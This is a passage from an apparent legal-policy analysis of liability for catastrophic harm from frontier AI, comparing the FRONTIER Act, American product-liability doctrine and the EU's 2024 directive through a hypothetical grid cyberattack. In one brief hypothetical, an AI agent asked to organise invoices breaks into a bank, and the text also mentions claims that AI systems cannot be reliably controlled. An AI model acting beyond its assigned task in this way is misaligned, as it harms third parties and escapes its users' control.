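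A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an "independent verification organization". This private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, assesses whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The state laws in California and New York have no similar requirement.

"Good enough" means "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

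This test looks like Hand's formula but can give very different answers. Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The FRONTIER Act compares the whole benefit of the model with the whole risk that remains. The earlier spending example gives these expected losses:

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected loss, $10 billion disaster | Expected loss, $200 billion disaster |
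|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 percent | $500 million | $10 billion |
| $50 million | 2 percent | $200 million | $4 billion |
| $120 million | 0.8 percent | $80 million | $1.6 billion |
| $400 million | 0.6 percent | $60 million | $1.2 billion |

Suppose the model's benefits are worth $2 billion. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the model passes even if its developer spends nothing on safety, because $2 billion is more than $500 million. Reasonable care would require the developer to spend $120 million. If the disaster would cost $200 billion, the model passes once the developer has spent $120 million, but reasonable care would require $400 million.

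For a less useful model, the test can be stricter than reasonable care. If the benefits are worth only $1 billion and the disaster would cost $200 billion, the model fails the test even with state-of-the-art precautions.

The bill's definition is therefore a sensible test of whether to release a model, but a poor guide to how much to spend on making it safe. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could justify almost any remaining risk, including risks it could remove cheaply. The bill would be better if it also required every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The Commerce Department could partly fix this through regulation, since the bill requires the department to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

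The verifiers have something closer to a state-of-the-art duty. To get a licence, a verifier must explain how its methods will keep up with changes in frontier AI, and the department must revoke the licence if advances in technology make those methods obsolete. In the grid case, a verifier that still relied on the fixed exercises after ranges had become the only credible test could lose its licence.

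The developer's own duty to reach the acceptable level is less direct. The bill provides fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its reports. But the response can consist of actions the developer "intends to take", and the bill lists no separate fine for falling short of the acceptable level. The department would decide by regulation when corrective action is mandatory.

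The government's strongest power applies when a catastrophic risk is imminent. The commerce secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to about 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. If a range test showed that a model already on sale could black out a city, and no safeguard worked, the secretary could use this power to suspend the model, which a rule that only required the test would not allow.

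### Who writes the standard, and whether states can add to it

Other proposals would give the government more control over the standard. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and for mandatory independent audits.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a similar plan in October. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable standards and update them regularly. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. The safeguards would be proportionate, with closer review of models that showed dangerous capabilities.

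Such a standard would be much easier to enforce than an undefined duty of care, because developers would know in advance what they had to do. But it would be hard to write. Choi showed that NIST's early software standards mostly went out of date, and NIST's later frameworks avoided that problem by requiring very little. NIST would have to revise a standard for cyber ranges as quickly as models outgrow the ranges. The standard might work if NIST specified what a test must be able to detect and let developers choose or build the test.

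The most recent proposal is a SAFE AI Act, which the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy outlined on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), proposes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. It doesn't specify what standard a framework would have to meet, and the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

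Anthropic has also offered legislators a template, its Frontier Model Transparency Framework. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and counts this one among the lightest. It requires disclosure of safety practices but, unlike the other eight, does not require security measures.

These proposals also differ on preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could demand more, and the coalition letter asks for the same. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Those subjects make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. This ban has no expiry date, whereas the one in the June draft was limited to three years.

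In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law. The July bill is narrower and leaves states free to enforce generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. These should include ordinary negligence law, so the hospital could still sue. But a state probably could not require every frontier developer to hire an auditor, even if the federal audits turned out to be weak.

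The case for federal preemption is that developers sell the same model everywhere, and fifty different audit rules would cost them money without a proportionate gain in safety. But so far the states have mostly copied one another, so a federal minimum would remove few real conflicts between their laws. A federal maximum would end state experiments that might show which rules work, such as Illinois's mandatory outside review.

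### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company that meets stated conditions from some liability. Ohio's data-breach law, for example, shields businesses that follow a recognised security framework. Several people have proposed a similar safe harbour for AI, which would protect developers from lawsuits if they submit to private inspection.

In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed that a government body license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could withdraw the licence of an organisation that ignored violations. California's SB 813 used a similar design, and an early version in 2025 would have given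 certified developers a defence against claims for injuries.

An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would have required less of developers in return for protection from liability. A frontier developer would not have been liable for very large disasters if it had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. No outside body would have had to certify that its safety measures were adequate. A developer that carelessly skipped the cyber range would have owed the hospital nothing, as long as it had published its reports. The bill would therefore have abandoned the reasonable care standard for the worst disasters, where it matters most.

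The case for certification is better. Unlike a jury, a specialist certifier can judge a technical decision when the developer makes it, and can update its standards every few months. A developer would know whether it met those standards, and the promise of protection would give it a reason to allow inspections.

Certification could also pay for research into better tests. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers because adequate tests don't exist yet. Much of the best independent work now comes from a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Steady demand for verification would bring in money and talent.

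But the same shortage of tests is the main reason to hesitate over immunity. If nobody can yet tell when a model is safe enough, a certificate can't prove that it is. Developers would also prefer the most lenient certifier, and a certifier that depends on their fees would have a reason to be lenient. Victims would bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes.

The harm a safe harbour does depends on how strict the certifier is. Suppose again that a disaster would cost $200 billion. If the certifier approves only developers that spend at least $120 million on safety, immunity changes little, because a victim who complained about the missing $280 million step would probably lose on causation. But if the certifier approves a developer that spends $50 million, immunity matters a great deal, because a victim could otherwise probably prove that spending the next $70 million would have prevented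 the disaster. Immunity removes the threat of that lawsuit, so the developer can save the $70 million and leave the public with an extra $2.4 billion in expected losses.

A legislature could reduce this danger by treating certification as evidence of reasonable care instead of a complete defence. A certified developer would start with an advantage, but the hospital could still win by showing that the certifier had missed something obvious. The amended SB 1047 took roughly this approach to a developer's protocol, making it one factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

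The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to accept verification without giving them protection from lawsuits in return. Licensed verifiers, however, would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless the claim was for death or serious physical injury and the claimant proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be found guilty of wilful misconduct.

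Some protection makes sense, since a small testing company could not survive a single lawsuit over a city-wide blackout and might otherwise refuse the work. But the protection also leaves a careless verifier with little to fear from lawsuits by the people it harms. The bill relies instead on the Commerce Department, which must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved are found not to have reached the acceptable level. The verifier can keep its licence only if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had failed to act.

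## Defective design and the state of the art in American product liability

In a product liability case, the hospital's lawyers would challenge the model itself rather than the developer's conduct, which they would challenge in a negligence case. They would have to prove that the model was defective when the developer sold it and that the defect caused the deaths.

This makes the cyber range less important as evidence. The range is a way of testing a model, so skipping it does not make the model defective. A developer could win without running any tests if nobody knew how to build a safer model, and could lose despite testing on an excellent range if it left out a safeguard that would have stopped the attack.

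### Three kinds of defect

Many of the modern definitions come from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A restatement summarises case law but does not bind courts. *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (Twerski and Henderson, 2009), by the two law professors who drafted this restatement, reviews what courts had done with it after ten years.

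According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design". Liability is strict, and the injured person need not show that the defect made the product unreasonably dangerous. A plaintiff might argue that a model that fails to follow its developer's instructions has departed from its intended design, which would make developers strictly liable for much misbehaviour. Courts would probably resist this argument, because the definition compares one copy of a product with the design that all copies share, and copies of a model are identical.

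A claim for failure to warn of a foreseeable danger could matter a lot to the parents of a teenager who uses a chatbot. It would not help the hospital much, because a criminal who wants to black out a city will ignore a warning.

The hospital would therefore have to show a design defect, and American courts have two main tests for that.

### Consumer expectations, and risk against utility

Under the consumer-expectations test, which comes from an earlier restatement of 1965, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Twerski and Henderson argue that the drafters were thinking mostly of manufacturing defects and of products that fail at their obvious purpose, such as a car whose steering fails as it leaves the dealership. They think the test leads to what they call the "jury's whim" when a product works as its designers intended and still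 hurts someone, because jurors then have only their own experience to go on.

An ordinary person might well expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide, but few people have expectations about how well a model should resist a skilled hacker. The hospital's patients were also not the model's customers.

Under the risk-utility test, the jury compares the product's design with a safer one. Under section 2(b) of the 1998 restatement, a design is defective if "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The jury also weighs the alternative's cost and any new dangers it would create.

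The two tests can lead to different results. In *Mikolajczyk v. Ford*, a drunk driver hit James Mikolajczyk's Ford Escort from behind at high speed, and Mikolajczyk died after his seat collapsed backwards. Most drivers would expect a seat to stay upright, but Ford presented evidence that a seat that gives way is safer overall across all kinds of collision. In 2008 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury to weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Consumer expectations would be one factor in that comparison.

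AI safeguards raise the same problem. A filter that blocked every question about grid equipment would have stopped the attacker, but it would also have stopped engineers from using the model to find and repair the same weaknesses.

Twerski and Henderson count 25 states that require a reasonable alternative design, five of them by statute. They argue that most of the others require one in practice, even if their courts say otherwise. Missouri's highest court has rejected both tests by name, but plaintiffs there keep losing when they have no credible alternative. Connecticut's highest court rejected the requirement in 1997, but Twerski and Henderson found no reported case there since then in which an ordinary design claim reached a jury without an alternative design. They are defending their own rule, however, and critics such as Marshall Shapo and Frank Vandall object that it forces injured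 people to pay for difficult technical proof.

California's rules matter most for AI because so many of the lawsuits are there. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can use either test, and once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where everyday experience tells people how safe a product should be. A California hospital would probably have to use the risk-utility test, but it would have a big advantage because the developer would have to prove that its cheaper safeguards were good enough.

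### How close this is to negligence

The risk-utility test is very close to the Hand test for negligence, and Twerski and Henderson say they meant it to be. Many courts were attached to the phrase "strict liability", and the drafters did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". They therefore described Hand's comparison in plain words and kept "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule itself.

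The drafters also insisted on a marginal comparison, in which the jury compares the product with a safer version of it rather than adding up all the benefits and harms of selling it. In the earlier spending example, this test gives the same answers as reasonable care. The FRONTIER Act compares a model's whole benefit with its whole remaining risk, which is the approach the drafters wanted to avoid.

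Some differences from negligence remain. The jury judges the product, so the hospital does not have to show who decided what inside the company. Commercial sellers and distributors can also be liable, so a cloud company that resold access to the model might owe damages even if it played no part in the design.

The marginal comparison gives developers an important protection. American courts have almost never held that a whole category of product is too dangerous to sell, leaving that decision to legislatures. Under the restatement's commentary, a court might still condemn a very dangerous product with very little social value, even without a safer alternative, but no court did so in the restatement's first ten years. Iowa's Supreme Court refused to do it for a trampoline, and a federal judge wanted to consider it for bullets that open into sharp claws, but was in dissent.

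So if no safeguard could have stopped the grid attack, the model probably has no design defect, no matter how dangerous it is. Germany's formula for nuclear plants leads to the opposite result.

### What the manufacturer could have built, and what it could have known

Four well-known cases show how courts have treated state-of-the-art evidence, both about what was feasible and about what was knowable.

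In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), the Texas Supreme Court defined the state of the art as what an industry could feasibly have done, not what it usually did. Samuel Bailey fell out of his fishing boat in 1973 when it hit a tree stump. The boat circled back with its motor running, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch to cut the motor when the driver left the controls. The dealer had sold the boat in 1971, and the inventor of one such switch testified that he began work on it in late 1972. The court held that the jury was entitled to hear this evidence, and the dealer won.

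A dissenting judge thought that the dealer had proved only custom: that nobody was selling the switch for boats, not that nobody could have made one. The inventor had needed no technical breakthrough, and devices that break an electrical circuit were very old. The same dispute could easily arise over an AI safeguard that combines familiar methods in a way no developer has yet tried.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos manufacturers argued that they could not have warned workers about a danger that nobody had discovered. New Jersey's Supreme Court did not allow this defence. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that a trial about what scientists might have discovered decades earlier would be slow and confusing. Like the court in *Borel*, it was also concerned about safety research, because the state of the art depends partly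 on how much an industry spends on that research.

The point about research applies strongly to frontier AI, where a few companies control access to the models and can decide which dangers to study. But a company cannot avoid a danger that no one could have discovered. Making it pay for the resulting harm compensates the victims and may encourage research, but cannot improve the product that hurt them.

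Two years later, the same court decided *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), brought by a woman whose teeth had turned grey because of an antibiotic she took as a small child. It confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that a drug company had to warn only of dangers that it knew or should have known about at the time. However, the court held the company to an expert's knowledge, as in *Borel*, and made it prove that the information had not been available.

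California took a similar view of warnings in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), another asbestos case. A manufacturer is liable for not warning of a risk that was knowable from the "generally recognized and prevailing best" scientific knowledge of the time. One unconfirmed paper might not be enough to make a risk knowable. Unlike in negligence, if the risk was knowable, the manufacturer cannot argue that a reasonable company would have thought a warning unnecessary.

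Most American courts now agree with *Feldman* and *Anderson* that a seller is not liable for risks that were unknowable when the product was sold, according to Twerski and Henderson. A small minority of courts judge the product by what is known at the time of trial, though they still weigh its risks against its usefulness.

State legislatures have given this evidence different effects.

| State | What the law provides | Effect |
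|---|---|---|
| Arizona and Iowa | The company proves that its product conformed to the state of the art | Complete defence |
| New Jersey | The company proves that no practical and feasible alternative design existed | Complete defence, with exceptions for some unusually dangerous products |
| Indiana and Kentucky | The company shows conformity with the state of the art | The law presumes that the product was not defective, but the plaintiff can rebut this |
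| Florida | The jury must consider what was known at the time of manufacture | One factor |

In Kentucky, conforming to the industry's prevailing standards can also create the presumption, so a developer that had only matched its rivals' safeguards might benefit from it.

A frontier developer will find it hard to argue that nobody knew AI was dangerous. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) collects warnings from the heads of the leading companies, including an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that there is about a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly". But a general warning does not show that a developer could have known about a particular weakness in a particular model. The developer's better argument would usually be that it could not have made the model safer.

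### What a safer model would look like

The hospital needs to show the jury a specific alternative design. The easiest to prove is probably a filter, a separate program that reads each request and blocks those that look like part of an attack. An expert can run the attacker's saved requests through the filter and count how many it stops. If it also lets nearly all legitimate requests through, the hospital has evidence of both feasibility and causation.

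A different training method is harder to prove as a safer alternative. The expert might say that the developer should have removed material about industrial control systems from the training data, or trained the model more thoroughly to refuse. Showing that this works without degrading the model might require training another one, which few plaintiffs could afford. Courts can be demanding about such proof. In one ladder case, a federal appeals court applying Texas law overturned a verdict for the injured man because his expert had never assessed the risks of the alternative ladder he proposed.

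Delaying release is not really an alternative design, because the same model would be just as dangerous six months later unless someone had invented a new safeguard by then. Arguing that the developer should have waited means arguing that it should not have sold the product yet, and courts have generally refused to decide that under product liability. The hospital would do better to argue this in negligence.

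Limiting access to vetted customers may not count as a design change, because the model stays the same. But most customers buy a service that includes the model, its filters and its account checks, so a court could treat vetting as part of the design. It could also treat open access as careless marketing. Twerski and Henderson say some claims of that kind, such as entrusting a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it, fall outside the restatement.

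A rival's safer model can help prove that a safer design was feasible, and for a training method it may be the only affordable proof. But it must be a real substitute. New York courts rejected a claim that ordinary cigarettes were defective because "light" ones had less tar and nicotine, since smokers did not regard the two as the same product. Similarly, a model that cannot attack a power grid because it is bad at programming is not a real substitute for one that programs well. A rival's model that programs equally well but refuses to attack the grid is much better evidence.

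The rival's method may also be secret. It proves that a safer model was possible, but the developer could reply that it had no access to the method. The hospital would answer, like the dissenting judge in *Boatland*, that a company with similar staff and money could have worked the method out. That answer is persuasive if the method combines published techniques, but weak if it took the rival three years of original research.

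The state of the art also depends on the date at which the product is judged. A boat leaves the dealer's control on the day of sale, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers sells access to it every day. If a rival published a better filter in March and the attack came in June, a court could reasonably judge the product by what was feasible in June. A developer that released the model for anyone to download in January has a stronger case for being judged by January's state of the art, because it cannot add the filter to copies that other people already have. This would make the law more lenient towards the form of release that is harder to correct.

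A plaintiff may not always need to show an alternative design. The Restatement lets a jury infer a defect when a product fails at its obvious purpose, as when a car's steering gives out. Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to organise some invoices and the agent breaks into a bank. The bank could argue that the agent malfunctioned by committing a crime nobody asked for. This argument could become important as agents do more work unsupervised. It would not help in the grid case, because the model did what its user wanted.

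### How courts have treated AI as a product

All of this assumes that a model is a product. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her design claim, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that the judge rejected the argument that software can never be a product.

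Bosman, Park and Robinson note in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* that the decision distinguished flaws in the app from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could complain that the app did not check users' ages, for example, but a complaint about the chatbot's words alone would be harder to bring as a product claim. If a model only explained how to attack a power grid, its developer might argue that the claim was about ideas. That argument would be weaker if the model itself broke into the grid's control system.

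Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Chambers treats it as extending product law to stand-alone AI systems. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the judge let the claims proceed while leaving open whether the chatbot was a product. The parties then settled before any ruling on the merits, so the decision shows only that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss.

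The largest group of cases is now in San Francisco. In February 2026 a court there agreed to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families, says in its *Case Update* that the shared question is whether one model, GPT-4o, is a defective product. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports that the families were still pursuing their claims there at the start of December.

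In April 2026, a federal judge let a related case against OpenAI continue. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and their estates sued separately. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause his estate's case because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the judge refused, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew or should have known about the particular risk. Knowing that a chatbot might encourage suicide is different from knowing that it might encourage murder. By the same reasoning, the hospital would need evidence about attacks on infrastructure, and general evidence about misuse might not be enough.

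A lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University is closer to the grid case because a third party committed the crime. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was first, in June 2026, with an 83-page complaint that describes ChatGPT as a dangerous product (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026). Eight more states sued on a single day in October, and *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a tenth sued later that month.

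These state cases may reveal less about defective design than their number suggests. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight October complaints mainly accused OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. A state can prove that a company misled its customers without proving that anyone could have built a better model. Iowa's complaint is more relevant to frontier safety because it includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

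The complaint that Platkin LLP helped file in November also makes no product liability claim. Four advocacy groups asked a California court for an injunction against five groups of companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, under a state law against unfair business practices. They allege that the companies have no reliable method of controlling their systems. That allegation would help the defendants in a design-defect case, because if nobody has a reliable method, the plaintiffs may be unable to identify a safer alternative.

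### Bills that would change the rules

Several proposals would settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Individuals, the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue over defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises about a product, or unreasonably dangerous products. A company that uses someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

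In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have gone further, calling for both criminal and civil liability when someone misuses an advanced model.

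Classifying an AI model as a product does not decide how safe it has to be. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gives a more detailed answer in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill published in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer and rule out the defence that an AI model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Complying with regulations or industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim.

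The bill keeps each state's existing tests for a defect but adds factors a court must consider. Under section 7(b), the court looks at whether a person could really "understand, direct, and countermand" the model's operations. Under section 7(c), it looks at whether the developer had reasonable safety and security measures, such as safeguards against misuse and monitoring after release. Section 7(d) covers testing before release, including tests for the ability to disrupt critical infrastructure.

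This would make the cyber range directly relevant, because the hospital could argue that inadequate testing was itself a reason to find the model defective, which is difficult under ordinary design law. Under the bill, controls also need evaluation under realistic conditions, not only in a laboratory or sandbox, so even a developer that used the range might have to explain why it was realistic enough.

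A developer would have to keep its test results and other safety records for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume the records would have hurt its case. This rule is sensible because defendants in this industry hold nearly all the evidence, and it gives companies a good reason to document their safety work.

Section 7(a) requires a court to apply these factors in light of the state of the art at the time of the developer's conduct. Following the state of the art is not a complete defence, because a developer that did so can still lose if its model fell short of the practices in sections 7(b) to 7(d). This rule would stop an industry from protecting itself by agreeing on low standards, at least where a court had confused the state of the art with custom.

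Most of the listed practices need only be "reasonable" or "appropriate", so a developer using state-of-the-art methods would normally meet them. But if nobody yet knows how to give people real control over a very capable model, a developer could use every available method and still fail under section 7(b). A court might then hold it liable for releasing the model at all, which American courts have long refused to do for other products. That may be the right policy for a model that can black out cities, but a legislature that wants it should say so explicitly. Otherwise, courts in states that require an alternative design could read the bill as changing nothing on this point.

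Developers of downloadable models have a further objection. The bill excuses a developer when someone else has substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm, unless the developer should have known that its release would make the alteration possible. Because it is widely known that people remove the safeguards from downloadable models, their developers could rarely use this excuse. The bill would also apply to models released before it became law, if the harm came afterwards. A developer can avoid this by withdrawing a hosted model, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

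The bill would also let a victim collect the full damages from any developer, distributor or user company that shared legal responsibility for the harm. This protects victims when one defendant has no money, but a small company that built a service on a frontier model could have to pay far more than its share of the blame warrants, and then recover the excess from the developer.

Changing the test for defects also would not ensure that a company could pay a judgment. Platkin LLP's complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. After a disaster of that size, an easier test would improve the hospital's chance of winning a judgment but might not get it much more money.

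## The European defence for undiscoverable defects

Most American courts excuse a seller for dangers that were unknowable at the time of sale. European law starts from a stricter rule, under which a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product however careful it was. But most EU countries reach a similar result by letting the manufacturer plead the development-risk defence if nobody could have discovered the defect.

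The defence dates from 1985. A new directive extends both the defence and the liability to software that reaches the EU market after 9 December 2026.

### Thalidomide and the compromise of 1985

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. The company had run no clinical trials on animals or people, according to Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*.

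Lawmakers then disagreed about who should pay for such disasters. In 1976 Germany made drug companies liable even for dangers that science could not yet detect, and the first draft of a European directive would have held every manufacturer to the same rule. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed to exempt a manufacturer that could prove the defect was undetectable. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 was a compromise that included this defence but let each country exclude it.

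Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products. Spain excluded it for medicines and food, France for blood products, and Germany for pharmaceuticals.

Izquierdo Grau describes the defence as a reaction to thalidomide that limited drug companies' liability. Yet the defence might not have helped thalidomide's maker, because a company that had run no trials would have struggled to prove that trials could not have found the danger. A frontier developer that releases a model after little testing would have the same difficulty.

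### The most advanced knowledge anyone could reach

A 1987 British statute included a version of the defence that referred to what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered. The European Commission thought this turned strict liability back into negligence, because a court could excuse a company for knowing no more than its competitors. The Commission took Britain to the EU's Court of Justice.

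In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the court dismissed the case because no British court had yet misapplied the wording. But it explained that a producer relying on the defence has to show that nobody could have found the defect, even with the most advanced science and technology of the time. Normal industry practice and what the particular producer knew are irrelevant, which puts the defence at the strictest end of the range from industry custom to the limits of knowledge.

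The court added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on sale. Its adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the hypothetical example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a finding in Chinese in a local journal, and thought it unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to know about it. Izquierdo Grau notes that machine translation and AI have made this kind of ignorance harder to plead. Trade secrets are a better modern example, because developers cannot read a rival's unpublished test results, even if those results are ahead of anything in a journal.

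Tesauro also thought that a single expert opinion could make a risk discoverable, even if most scientists disagreed. This standard is stricter than California's rule on warnings, under which one unconfirmed paper might not count.

### Known risks that nobody can detect

Sometimes people know that a few units of a product are dangerous but cannot tell which ones. *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) concerned 114 people in England who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried a hepatitis virus, but for part of the period no test could show which bags contained it.

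Mr Justice Burton rejected the defence. He reasoned that once accessible knowledge revealed the risk, a producer that kept supplying the product was liable for the harm, even if it could not identify the infected bags. The defence covered only kinds of risk that nobody knew about. He also refused to consider whether the blood service could have avoided the infections, because that would have reintroduced negligence. Later English judges disagreed with him about avoidability.

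Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view of the defence in 1995, in a case about a mineral-water bottle that exploded. In 1999, however, a Dutch court accepted the defence for a transfusion of blood with HIV that the tests of the time could not detect. None of these decisions binds courts in the rest of the EU.

Burton's reading seems better. A producer that knows about a risk can insure against it, raise its price to cover it, warn people or stop selling. The main reason for excusing a producer is that it can do none of these things about a wholly unknown danger.

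### What the new directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and treats its developer as the manufacturer. If another company builds a frontier model into its own product, a victim may be able to sue both companies.

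An old model also comes under the new rules if it is substantially modified, because the law then treats it as a new product. Such a modification can result from an AI system's continuous learning.

Information is not a product, however, so a developer whose model only gave the attacker instructions could raise much the same objection as in an American court.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier has no commercial purpose. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) tentatively concludes that a free tool on a company's website falls outside this exemption, because the business context matters more than the fact that the tool is free. By that reasoning, a frontier company that gives away a downloadable model to promote its business would be liable for defects in it.

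Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If the blackout hit a European city, the families of patients who died could claim, but the hospital could not recover the cost of its ruined equipment, nor could a shop recover its lost sales. Within these limits the liability is broad. Januschewsky notes that the directive removes the old €500 deduction for property damage, and that no country may cap the total damages a company must pay.

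A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider foreseeable uses, cybersecurity rules and the product's ability to keep learning. A rival's better product does not by itself prove a defect. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. But the families must first show that the model was defective. The public may have a right to expect a model to resist crude attempts at misuse, but not the cleverest ones.

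### How long a developer has to keep up

The 1985 defence depended on whether anyone could have discovered the defect when the product went into circulation. Article 11(1)(e) of the new directive refers to knowledge at that time "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore has control until it shuts the model down.

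The word "or" is unfortunate because a developer could treat it as a choice and argue that it need only show the defect was undiscoverable on release day, whatever researchers learned afterwards. But the directive's introductory recital on the defence mentions only the period of control. A court should follow the recital, because the developer's reading would give the added words about control almost no effect.

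The end of the period is also unclear. After a blackout, investigators would probably find the defect while the developer was still running the model. Under a literal reading, their discovery would defeat the defence in every such case. A more sensible court would consider only what people could have discovered before the harm.

Control is an awkward test for downloadable models because it depends on whether the developer can supply an update, even if it cannot make anyone install it. A developer that still publishes new versions may therefore keep legal control over copies it cannot reach. The recitals excuse a manufacturer if the owner ignores a security update, which is reasonable for a product like a television. But in the grid case, the owner who ignores the update could be the attacker, who wants the old version because it is easier to misuse.

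Manufacturers also have a defence if the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. The development-risk defence remains, so a developer can still escape liability for not supplying an update if nobody could have known it was necessary.

### Disclosure and presumptions

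The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must compile specially. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes the model was defective.

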